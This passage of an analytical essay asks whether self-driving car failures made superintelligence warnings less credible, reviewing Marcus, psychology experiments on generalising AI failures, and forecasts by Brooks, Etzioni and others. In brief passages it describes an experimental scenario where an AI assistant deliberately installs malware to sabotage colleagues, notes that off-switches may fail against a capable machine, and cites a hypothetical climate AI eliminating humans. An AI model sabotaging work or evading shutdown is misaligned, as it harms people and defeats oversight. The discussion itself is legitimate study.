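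Much of the other evidence came from medicine. Marcus wrote that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning and that IBM had sold off Watson, which it had once pitched as a revolution in medicine. But Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, before the deep-learning boom, so its failure is better evidence about AI marketing than about deep learning.

Driving was his example of a job where one mistake can kill. A Tesla in "Full Self-Driving" mode had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and the human driver had to take over. He warned that self-driving companies had bet tens of billions of dollars on scaling and might lose the money. The argument had changed direction since 2018, and doubts about language models were now a reason to worry about cars.

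Hinton took the opposite view, and Marcus quotes him as saying in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. Marcus ended his essay more hopefully than its title suggests, writing that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years because more researchers were building systems that combine neural networks with symbols.

### Whether the winter came

Some early evidence against an AI winter was available at the time. *AI Winter Sets In*, which despite its title argues that the field could avoid one, reports that venture funding for AI rose by more than 70% in 2018, to $9.3 billion. Verdict reported that AI investment in Britain reached a record in 2019. By March 2020, people were asking whether a winter was coming often enough for AIhub (2020) to put the question to seven experts. In September 2021, Fortune ran a newsletter headlined *A.I. keeps on trucking despite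 threats of a long and cold winter* (2021).

These figures cover different places and years and don't form a continuous record for 2018 to 2021. But in an AI winter, money and researchers leave the whole field, which would be hard to miss. Marcus, who had good reason to notice one, complained in 2022 that almost all research investment had instead moved towards deep learning.

Research also continued. François Chollet, who wrote a popular deep-learning toolkit, said in 2018 that about 100 times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014 and that progress was the slowest in five years. Within the next few years, researchers produced GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged that another AI winter was possible but found "little sense of doom among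 researchers".

*AI Winter Sets In* attributes the field's resilience to its revenue. Search engines, advertising and recommendation systems were already making money from machine learning, and companies had little reason to abandon working systems because self-driving cars were late. The field also depended less on government grants than it had in the 1980s, when Drew McDermott described his worst case.

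Marcus's conditional forecast of 2018 was wrong about funding, because the cars did disappoint but the downturn that followed was confined to their own industry. In October 2022, Oreskovic announced a long, cold winter only for self-driving cars. But investors could go by sales figures and product demonstrations, which most of the public did not have.

### Which limits held

Several of the limits Marcus described in 2018 no longer hold. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of "schmister", an invented word for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Current chatbots can use a made-up word correctly after a one-sentence definition. He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now answer these routinely.

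Reasoning has improved far more than the 2022 essay would have led a reader to expect. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best AI score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI (2026) reported in an article with the apt title *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

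Mathematics might be a special case, since a computer can check many answers and a developer can train on the results. A better test of Marcus's central claim is how systems handle new situations. In 2022 he pointed to NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program built on explicit rules had beaten the best deep-learning entries at it by 3 to 1. ARC-AGI-3 similarly puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about half of one percent. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the standard conditions (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

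It scored 99.9% when it ran with extra software OpenAI had designed to manage its working context. Marcus could reasonably claim some support from that gap, since he has long argued that a network needs other machinery around it. Besides differing from GPT-3 in size, today's systems are trained to reason in steps and can write and run ordinary computer programs. The field got past the supposed wall while keeping deep learning at the centre of these systems, but the record does not show that scaling alone would have been enough.

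Other weaknesses have persisted. Nobody can yet tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular answer, or guarantee how it will behave in a situation outside its training. Marcus was right that Hinton's five-year forecast for radiology was wrong. He returned to edge cases in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* and argued that more complicated settings produce more of them. Waymo's trouble with flooded streets in 2026 fits his argument well. The company has managed edge cases well enough to run a taxi service, but it has not relied on learning alone.

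The argument about a wall returned in late 2024, when Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* discussed remarks about scaling by Ilya Sutskever, one of its most influential advocates. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That description is narrower than the essay's title, though it matches much of the text. He compares language models to the fast, automatic part of human thinking and classical AI to the slow, deliberate part. He wants researchers to combine them but doesn't claim that this would be enough. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

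## How people generalise from one AI failure to others

Marcus and Piekniewski had technical reasons for generalising from self-driving cars to deep learning. Most people who heard about the Tempe crash had no opinion about neural networks, so if the crash changed what they thought of other AI, their reasoning must have been simpler. Psychologists and economists have since run experiments on how people react when a machine makes a mistake.

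### From one algorithm to the next

In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how much home care its disabled residents would receive. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung had 205 Americans read a news article about her. In half of the copies, the researchers changed "algorithm" to "person". Readers then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

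The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small gap of 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader from the algorithm group would be more pessimistic than one from the person group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the change of wording had no effect. Readers also expected the second *person* to fail more often than not, so they generalised from people too, but less.

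The researchers use the term "algorithmic transference" to mean that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The difference was almost the same in a nationally representative sample (0.35 standard deviations) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). In another study, participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

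Everyone who rated Kentucky's algorithm in the Arkansas study had first read about a failure, so some of the gap could be distrust of algorithms that they already had. Longoni and colleagues argue that the main cause is that people think AI systems resemble one another more than humans do. They asked 502 participants how similar the algorithms (or the people) doing this kind of work were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people scored 4.46. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures.

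They then tried to remove the effect by telling some participants that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. The expected failure rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer reliably different from the rating for a person. If participants had simply distrusted algorithms, the effect would not have disappeared so easily. But the instruction came close to telling people not to generalise, and news stories rarely include anything like it.

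In one study, researchers described the same benefits scandal as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected failure from another algorithm (5.14) more than from another person (4.46) or brand (4.21). So readers who blamed the Tempe crash on Uber probably generalised less than those who blamed it on a computer, and early headlines supported both interpretations.

In the other study, the gap disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. That exception would protect the reputation of a program whose user checks its work, but not that of a robotaxi or of the superintelligent machines people warn about, since the fear is that nobody will be able to overrule those machines.

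Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect but explain it differently. In all four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, each in a different setting, people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

The two explanations have different consequences for the hypothesis. People who think all AI systems are alike will expect other systems to be bad now, while people who think AI can't learn from mistakes will also expect it to stay bad, which is a reason to dismiss forecasts of rapid progress. The belief that AI can't learn from mistakes was wrong about Uber's system, which handled a replay of the crash after about six months of engineering.

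### From one task to another

In every comparison by Longoni and colleagues, the second algorithm did the same kind of work as the first, much as Waymo's car does the same kind of work as Uber's. The hypothesis requires people to generalise further, from a car to programs that write, reason or do research, and then to programs that don't exist yet.

Some evidence suggests that people carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy differed by task, so a careful user would have judged it afresh each time. But for every 10 percentage points higher that participants estimated the assistant's accuracy at the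 end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

At that rate, a 30-point loss of confidence in an AI's driving would become a loss of 9 to 12 points for the next task, and 3 to 5 points if the belief carried over once more. Even these figures are generous to the hypothesis, because Biswas and colleagues' participants judged the same assistant throughout, whereas a car and a chatbot come from different companies and have little in common that a user can see.

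Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which participants used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, participants became less willing to use unrelated ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

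Other evidence suggests that people limit how far they generalise. According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who learned how a language model did in mathematics changed their expectations of it in physics but not in literature. If people don't generalise from mathematics to literature within one program, they may not generalise from one program's driving to another's reasoning. That probably depends on whether they think of driving as a test of intelligence or as a mechanical skill.

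### Failing at something easy

Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux explain why a failure at driving in particular might do so much damage to people's confidence in AI. People judge one another's ability partly by the difficulty of the tasks they get right and wrong. A student who can't add fractions is probably weak at mathematics, but even an excellent one may miss the hardest question on the exam.

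Suppose a machine is equally likely to be capable or incapable. On an easy task, a capable machine fails 1% of the time and an incapable one 20%. One failure then raises the chance that the machine is incapable from 50% to 95%. On a hard task, where a capable machine fails 60% of the time and an incapable one 90%, one failure raises that chance from 50% to only 60%.

This reasoning is sound if the observer knows which tasks are easy *for the machine*. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people partly substitute what is easy for humans, which they call human projection. In their model,

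$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is how difficult a task is for humans, $\delta_A$ is how difficult it really is for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}_A$ is how difficult people think it is for the AI. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the projection. At 0 people judge the machine on its own terms, and at 1 they treat it as a human.

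Most adults can learn to drive, and experienced drivers do it while talking or listening to the radio. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, driving has a difficulty of 10 for a human and 80 for a machine. Someone whose estimate of the machine's difficulty falls halfway between the two ($\lambda = 0.5$) will put it at 45, and will take the machine's failure as a much worse sign than it is.

The same mistake would have made people too hopeful beforehand. If driving seems easy, a promise of robotaxis in two years sounds reasonable, and missing the date looks like failing at something simple. Projection could therefore have made the public both more likely to believe the deadlines and harsher on the companies that missed them. Roboticists have long known that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines (Moravec's paradox), but there is no reason to expect the public to know this.

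### Testing human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its mistakes were almost unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems.

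Participants expected a different pattern. The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it an 80% chance of success on average, falling from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. For every additional 10 percentage points of humans who failed a problem, they lowered their prediction by about 3 points. Another group, who predicted a random person's answers, lowered theirs by nearly 7. So people expected problems that were harder for humans to be harder for ChatGPT too, but they relied on human difficulty only about half as much as they did when predicting a person's answers.

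The researchers then showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to predict its answer to a different, hard problem. Confidence fell further after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, as the model predicts. But the effect was small. The researchers estimated that failing one of the easiest problems lowered confidence by about 5 percentage points more than failing one of the hardest.

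Successes had a larger effect. Solving one of the hardest problems raised confidence by about 13 points more than solving one of the easiest. If people judge AI this way outside the laboratory, their confidence in a program should rise more when it does something few humans can do than it falls when another program fails at something easy. That would be a problem for the hypothesis, because AlphaGo's successors and GPT-3 appeared during the same years that robotaxis were running late.

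A field experiment shows that the strangeness of an error also affects whether people choose to use a chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with a website whose chatbot, Dewey, gives parenting advice, and showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were easier to understand as mistakes, as when a parent asks which car seat to buy and gets advice on where to install one rather than on brands of baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

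Self-driving cars make strange mistakes. If a human driver had hit Herzberg because he was looking at his phone, everyone would have understood the error. Uber's system detected her from over 100 metres away and then alternated between labelling her a vehicle and an unknown object. A person who did that would have something seriously wrong with them, so a reader who judged the car as they would a person would conclude that it was hopeless, even if it drove well the rest of the time.

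One later experiment counts against human projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents.

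The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but the kind of error made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, so the kind of error may matter, but too little to change what people do.

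The two results may be compatible. Anthis and colleagues' participants had seen ten attempts and a summary of the score, so they had much less to guess than people who know of one crash. People are most tempted to compare a machine with a human when they have to guess a lot about it. Anthis and colleagues also point out that people readily rely on calculators for arithmetic, even though calculators can't talk or move. With enough experience, people can learn that a machine is good at one thing and useless at another, but few people in 2018 had any experience with a driverless car.

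### Too stupid to fear, or too dangerous to trust

Even if people did generalise from the car to AI as a whole, they could have drawn either of two conclusions.

One way to generalise from the failures of self-driving cars is to infer that AI is too incompetent to be a threat, since it cannot even drive. The hypothesis that disappointment with self-driving cars made superintelligence warnings less plausible depends on this inference. Someone who reasons this way expects less of AI in future, so a warning about machines that outthink humanity sounds absurd to them.

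People who conclude from the fatal self-driving crash in Tempe that AI kills people by mistake, and that nobody should rely on it, may find warnings about superintelligence more plausible. Hawking and his co-authors argued that the long-term outcome depends on whether anyone can control superintelligent machines, and in Tempe a company had put a machine on public roads without adequate control over it. A person can also distrust AI and doubt its abilities, and so worry about incompetent AI in cars and hospitals while dismissing superintelligence as science fiction.

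*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested for moral spillover, which happens when people's moral judgement of one individual changes their judgement of its whole group. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, harming its colleagues.

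Reading about the sabotage made people think worse of the whole group. On a 7-point scale of how likely assistants in general were to act immorally, the average rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, which is in tension with the asymmetry Longoni and colleagues found.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general and humans in general. This time the sabotage lowered people's moral opinion of all AIs but not of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, which is also Longoni and colleagues' explanation. A simpler possibility is that people have met thousands of humans but know far less about AIs, so one bad AI changes their opinion more than one bad human does.

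Participants in the second experiment explicitly judged AI as a whole after learning about one system, and they came to expect *bad behaviour* from AI in general. That would tend to make warnings about AI more believable. The comparison with Tempe is loose, though, because Ezal, unlike Uber's car, meant to do harm.

Studies of blame for car crashes don't settle whether people see a self-driving car as weak or dangerous, since someone who blames the car might think either. The findings are also mixed. In a study by Hong, which Manoli and colleagues describe, 248 people read about crashes and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the victim died. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people found it more permissible for an automated vehicle to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver.

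Most of the other measurements are ambiguous in the same way. A participant who rates an algorithm's likelihood of error at 6 out of 7 might think that AI is weak or that it is dangerous.

| Experiments | What failed | What people then judged | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | A government algorithm | Another algorithm with the same job | Expected errors, willingness to apply for services, trust in the agency |
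| Dai and colleagues | An AI system | Other AI systems | How broadly people generalised the error |
| Manoli and colleagues | An AI assistant, on purpose | Similar assistants, or all AIs | Expected moral and immoral behaviour, moral concern for AIs |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | ChatGPT or a parenting chatbot | The same program | Predicted success, trust, use |
| Anthis and colleagues | A diagram tool | The same tool | Bids to use it, general expectations of AI |
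| Biswas and colleagues | A simulated assistant | The same assistant at a new task | Believed accuracy, reliance |

None of these outcomes measures beliefs about superintelligence or about what AI will be able to do in ten years. The closest is predicted success, but that concerns only the next problem on a test.

### From the laboratory to 2018

Most of these participants were reading short descriptions on a screen, often for less than a dollar. The researchers usually asked for a judgement within minutes of describing the failure. A rating that moves by half a point on a 7-point scale may return to where it started within a week. Dreyfuss and Raux did measure a real choice, whether parents used the chatbot after the experiment, but very few did. The share was 3.3% among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes and 1.3% among the others.

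However, a real death that is in the news for weeks may affect people far more than a paragraph about benefits calculations, so the experiments could understate the effect of the Tempe crash.

These experiments are less informative about the missed deadlines, because in all of them something visibly goes wrong and participants know what it was. People can easily overlook the absence of promised robotaxis, or blame it on regulators, lawyers or Elon Musk. An experiment on missed deadlines would have to show people a broken promise about one technology and then ask what they expect of another.

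All the participants also answered after 2018. Many had presumably already heard about the crash, and those in the experiments from late 2023 onwards had lived through the release of ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of getting a mathematics problem right, compared with 64% for a random human. People in 2018 had no chatbot of that quality, so they may have had less reason to think well of AI and fewer successes to weigh against the crash.

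## Whether slow progress in driving counts against superintelligence warnings

The experiments show what people infer when a machine fails, but not whether late robotaxis are a good reason to doubt warnings about superintelligence. Several AI researchers and forecasters addressed that question between 2019 and 2023.

### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the simplest version of the argument in a May 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence could certainly drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars do. He used Chris Urmson's forecast that self-driving cars were 30 to 50 years away, which put AGI at least that far off. It was probably much further, because Brooks thought driving needed only a small part of human intelligence. He concluded that nobody could yet say anything sensible about the threat from AGI, since it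 would arrive in a world nobody can predict.

Brooks was responding to some very confident people, such as the 37% of those surveyed at a 2018 conference on human-level AI who expected it within five to ten years. But he also called the 18 experts in a book by Martin Ford "wildly optimistic", and their average guess for human-level AI was 2099. Urmson's range for self-driving cars ends around 2069, so slow progress on the cars is no reason to think 2099 is too early. Brooks's own guess was 2200, which he based on his general view of how hard intelligence is.

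Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years was also a poor measure of what the technology could do. In interviews that a reader quoted under the post, he expected small driverless services within five years, followed by decades of gradual adoption. Brooks correctly replied that the early services would not be Level 5, but much of the 30 to 50 years would go to replacing cars on the road.

A forecast for self-driving cars based on ordinary engineering also can't rule out an invention that would speed up engineering. If somebody built AGI in 2030, it could presumably learn to drive or write the software for a car that does, and self-driving cars would arrive soon afterwards. The lower bound would still hold, but the forecast for the cars would have been wrong.

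Another reader objected that AGI had not been delayed, and that the public's idea of when it would arrive had just become more realistic. Brooks agreed and said he had meant the title ironically. Both assumed that public expectations had fallen, which is the third link of the hypothesis, but neither offered data.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed four achievements that would warn of human-level AI well before it arrived, as canaries once warned miners of poisonous gas. His MIT Technology Review article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, listed self-driving cars, AI doctors, a program that decides for itself what it needs to learn and how, and a program that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Amazon's Alexa had just failed the conversation test when he told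 it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and it couldn't suggest a solution.

He counted "human-level driving" as a warning sign of superintelligence because a car must make life-and-death decisions in real time among unpredictable people. He did not count winning at Go, because he thought most of the intelligence in such programs came from the people who had framed the problem. He noted that self-driving cars were further away than boosters such as Musk had expected. Until warning signs appeared, he thought, worrying about superintelligence was a distraction from problems like AI's effect on jobs.

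Etzioni made two inferences, and only the first is safe. The first is that if a machine masters all four tasks, human-level AI is probably closer than it was. The second is that human-level AI is far away as long as machines haven't mastered those tasks. That holds only if they master them early enough before human-level AI arrives to leave time to act, and he gave no estimate of how early that would be.

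Daniel Kokotajlo's *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints the article with objections between its paragraphs, targets this gap. Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, accepted that most of the canaries were good signs and that a program able to formulate its own learning problems was unlikely within ten years. But he thought that making AGI safe could take many years. If the work takes 15 years and the last canary dies ten years before AGI, anyone who waits for that canary before starting will finish five years after AGI arrives.

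Etzioni had written that there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Kokotajlo called this naive, since researchers have written extensively about why off-switches may fail against a machine smart enough to anticipate them. Writing as Covid was spreading, he compared waiting for canaries, or early warning signs, to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak has begun.

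They also disagreed about small probabilities. Etzioni saw preparing for an unlikely catastrophe because it would be so terrible as a version of Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to act as if God exists. Such reasoning can justify almost anything. Kokotajlo answered that people buckle their seat belts and insure their houses against events less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. His argument is stronger unless the probability is minute, and Etzioni's canaries can't show that it is.

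Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017. People who see smoke will often stay put if everyone around them does, and a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that no achievement in AI would have this effect, because experts would disagree about what each one meant until very late. Even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903.

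Many insiders erred in the opposite direction when they set robotaxi deadlines, so the Wrights' example shows only that insiders' dates are unreliable. People can check Etzioni's list of canaries, but, as Kokotajlo complained, he chose them by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a more systematic method, in which experts name milestones and draw diagrams of which ones lead to which others. A milestone that many later ones depend on makes a better canary than one that merely seems difficult. It isn't obvious that driving would qualify, since little else in AI seems to depend on it.

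### Mitchell's fallacies and Moravec's paradox

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opens her essay on why AI keeps disappointing people with the missed 2020 deadlines for self-driving cars. She blames the disappointment on four mistaken assumptions.

One assumption she disputes is that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. She also criticises the habit of describing programs with words such as "read" and "understand", which makes them sound more capable than they are. When a program beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were better readers. Finally, she objects to the idea that intelligence is all in the brain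 and needs no body.

The remaining fallacy she identifies is that whatever is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was far easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. He explained that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for perhaps a billion years, while abstract reasoning is a recent and thin addition. People find walking down a crowded street effortless because the machinery for it is old and elaborate and works without their awareness.

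These points are good reasons to distrust a confident date for driverless cars, but they don't support inferring that superintelligence will be late too. If success at a narrow task such as driving isn't progress towards superintelligence, then failure at it isn't evidence that superintelligence is out of reach. And if Moravec was right, a machine might master mathematics and programming while it was still a mediocre driver. Those are the skills a machine needs to improve its own design, which is what the warnings of 2014 were about. Using driverless cars as an early sign of superintelligence would then be worse than having no sign, because their absence could reassure people after the danger had arrived.

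Mitchell criticises the warnings on other grounds. Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal, and Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by eliminating humans. Mitchell replies that such a machine would be brilliant but lack basic common sense, and that in people, intelligence seems inseparable from emotions, values and a sense of self. She had made a similar case against Russell in an October 2019 New York Times article, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*, concluding that such speculation was no basis for policy.

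Her claim about human intelligence may well be right, but it isn't clear that it extends to machines. Bostrom and Russell can also answer that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A swindler, for example, can understand what his victims want without caring about it. Either way, her objection to Bostrom would have been just as strong if robotaxis had arrived on time.

Moravec's paradox has since had a mixed record. Mitchell lists carrying on a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and chatbots now do it well. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in one suburb years before any program could do research-level mathematics. But by late 2026, AI had solved nearly all of the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, and still no car could drive itself everywhere people drive.

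People who issue warnings have changed their evidence accordingly. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors led with self-driving cars. In late 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, declared that superintelligence was arriving, days after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with help from its chatbot, Claude. Wang alluded to the proof without naming it, and it was still unverified, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He expected future models to automate AI research.

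### How far the odds should move

Some arithmetic helps to show what the sceptics and their critics disagree about. Suppose that in 2018 somebody gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. Then the companies miss their robotaxi deadlines. Suppose this had a 70% chance of happening if human-level AI was near ($N$), since driving has difficulties of its own, and a 95% chance if it wasn't. Writing $M$ for the missed deadlines, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

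$$P(N \mid M) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.14}{0.90} \approx 16\%$$

So the missed deadlines lower the estimate only slightly, from 20% to 16%. But someone who thinks that companies on the verge of human-level AI would almost certainly have solved driving might replace 0.7 with 0.2, which lowers the estimate to 5%.

These numbers are illustrative. Both people agree about the starting point and about what to expect if human-level AI is far away. They disagree only about how surprising late robotaxis would be if it is near.

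A reader can check whether a figure is sensible by asking what the same person would have concluded if the companies had met their deadlines.

| Chance of missed deadlines if human-level AI is near | Estimate after missed deadlines | Estimate if the companies had met them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 80% |

Anyone who lowers their estimate to 5% because self-driving cars were delayed must also accept that their arrival on time would have raised it to 80%. Few sceptics would have accepted that. If Ford had launched its taxis in 2021, sceptics would probably have said that driving was a narrow skill. Even the middle row may be too generous to them, since a taxi service is weak evidence for an estimate as high as 60%.

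The dates are another reason to prefer a high figure. If human-level AI arrived in 2033, self-driving cars could be ten years late and still come first. A person who chooses 0.2 has to believe both that driving is one of the easier tasks for a human-level machine and that engineers would have solved it more than a decade before such a machine existed.

Even a pessimistic forecast of AI progress, such as a 5% chance of human-level AI within 15 years, leaves reason to take the warnings seriously. That chance is far higher than the minute probabilities of Pascal's wager, and most people would insure against a 5% chance of losing their house. Human-level AI falls short of superintelligence, and neither would necessarily be catastrophic, so the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. How far below depends on whether such systems can be controlled, and slow progress in driving provides little evidence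 about that.

### A forecast for 2043

The most detailed sceptical forecast of those years is an essay contest entry by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. To reach this figure, they break the event into ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

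In the essay, Ari Allyn-Feuer cites a prediction about driving as part of his forecasting record. He wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, because of the long tail. He counts this as a success, which is a little generous, since Waymo had opened its Phoenix service to the public by then. The essay also says that self-driving vehicles would not meet its target by themselves, even if cars, trucks and tractors drove more safely than people and were on course to replace every human driver.

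Three of the ten steps resemble the problems that held up the cars: inventing the right algorithms (60%), finding a way for machines to learn faster than people do (40%), and building cheap, capable robots (60%). If all three were certain, the overall probability would rise only to about 2.8%. Most of the pessimism comes from the other steps. The least likely, at 16%, is getting the cost of running such an AI below $25 an hour. Possible wars, pandemics, regulation and chip shortages lower the estimate further.

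Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI could threaten humanity's existence and is worth worrying about now. They also point out that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe with a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a lethal virus, however much it cost to run. Their 0.4% estimate doesn't cover that kind of warning.

### Musk's two sets of predictions

Elon Musk both promised robotaxis and warned about superintelligence. He was wrong about the cars year after year, so it would be natural to discount his warnings too.

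People who believed superintelligence was dangerous only because Musk said so could reasonably doubt it after his poor predictions about self-driving cars. His record doesn't affect the arguments of Bostrom, Russell or Hawking, who were not selling robotaxis, and those arguments can still be good when Musk repeats them.

Musk's record on self-driving cars is most relevant to the dates in his AI warnings. Full autonomy took about five times as long as he said. The same correction would turn his 2014 warning of danger within five to ten years into one for roughly 2039 to 2064, close to the median dates that AI researchers gave in the surveys of 2016 and 2018. Nobody should take that calculation too seriously, but someone whose predictions are always too early may still be right about what will happen.

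Musk also had different motives for the two kinds of prediction. Promising self-driving cars soon helped Tesla sell cars and shares, while warning about AI did not. He became less disinterested when he later founded an AI company. Both kinds of prediction could still come from a habit of expecting all technology to advance faster than it does. In that case, his warnings deserve less trust on timing, but not because he was selling something.

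It is harder to establish whether Musk's missed dates did discredit the warnings. Sceptics saw him as a leading proponent of them, and Etzioni (2017) began a public lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, with what Musk had told people about AI. Yet the three best-known critics who discussed both self-driving cars and superintelligence did not use Musk's record against the warnings. Brooks's 2019 post lists Musk's failed promises about cars, but its argument about AGI relies on Urmson. Etzioni's canary article mentions Musk as a booster of self-driving and names Bostrom and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, as the people warning about superintelligence. Mitchell makes the same division. If these critics had thought Musk's record was a good reason to dismiss the warnings, they would probably have said so in these pieces.

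Ordinary readers may have been less careful. Someone who knew Musk because he kept promising robotaxis could easily have discounted his remarks about AI too, but that would be a judgement of Musk and might not change their opinion of AI.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy revived the comparison between cars and AGI in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy had worked at OpenAI and had led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, and he said many of his intuitions about AI came from those five years at Tesla. A truck at Carnegie Mellon had driven itself in 1986, and Waymo gave him a ride in about 2014 that seemed perfect. More than a decade after that ride, he thought self-driving was still nowhere near done.

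Karpathy said self-driving improved slowly because each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Tesla gained two or three nines while he worked there. He expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, to improve slowly after impressive demonstrations too, and he put AGI about ten years away.

Karpathy used driving differently from Brooks. He took self-driving cars as an example of how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product, and never suggested that AGI had to wait for them. His date for AGI, around 2035, was also much earlier than Brooks's and well within the range that Brooks and Etzioni had treated as alarmist. So by 2025 a sceptic could reason from the slow progress of self-driving cars and still expect AGI within a decade.

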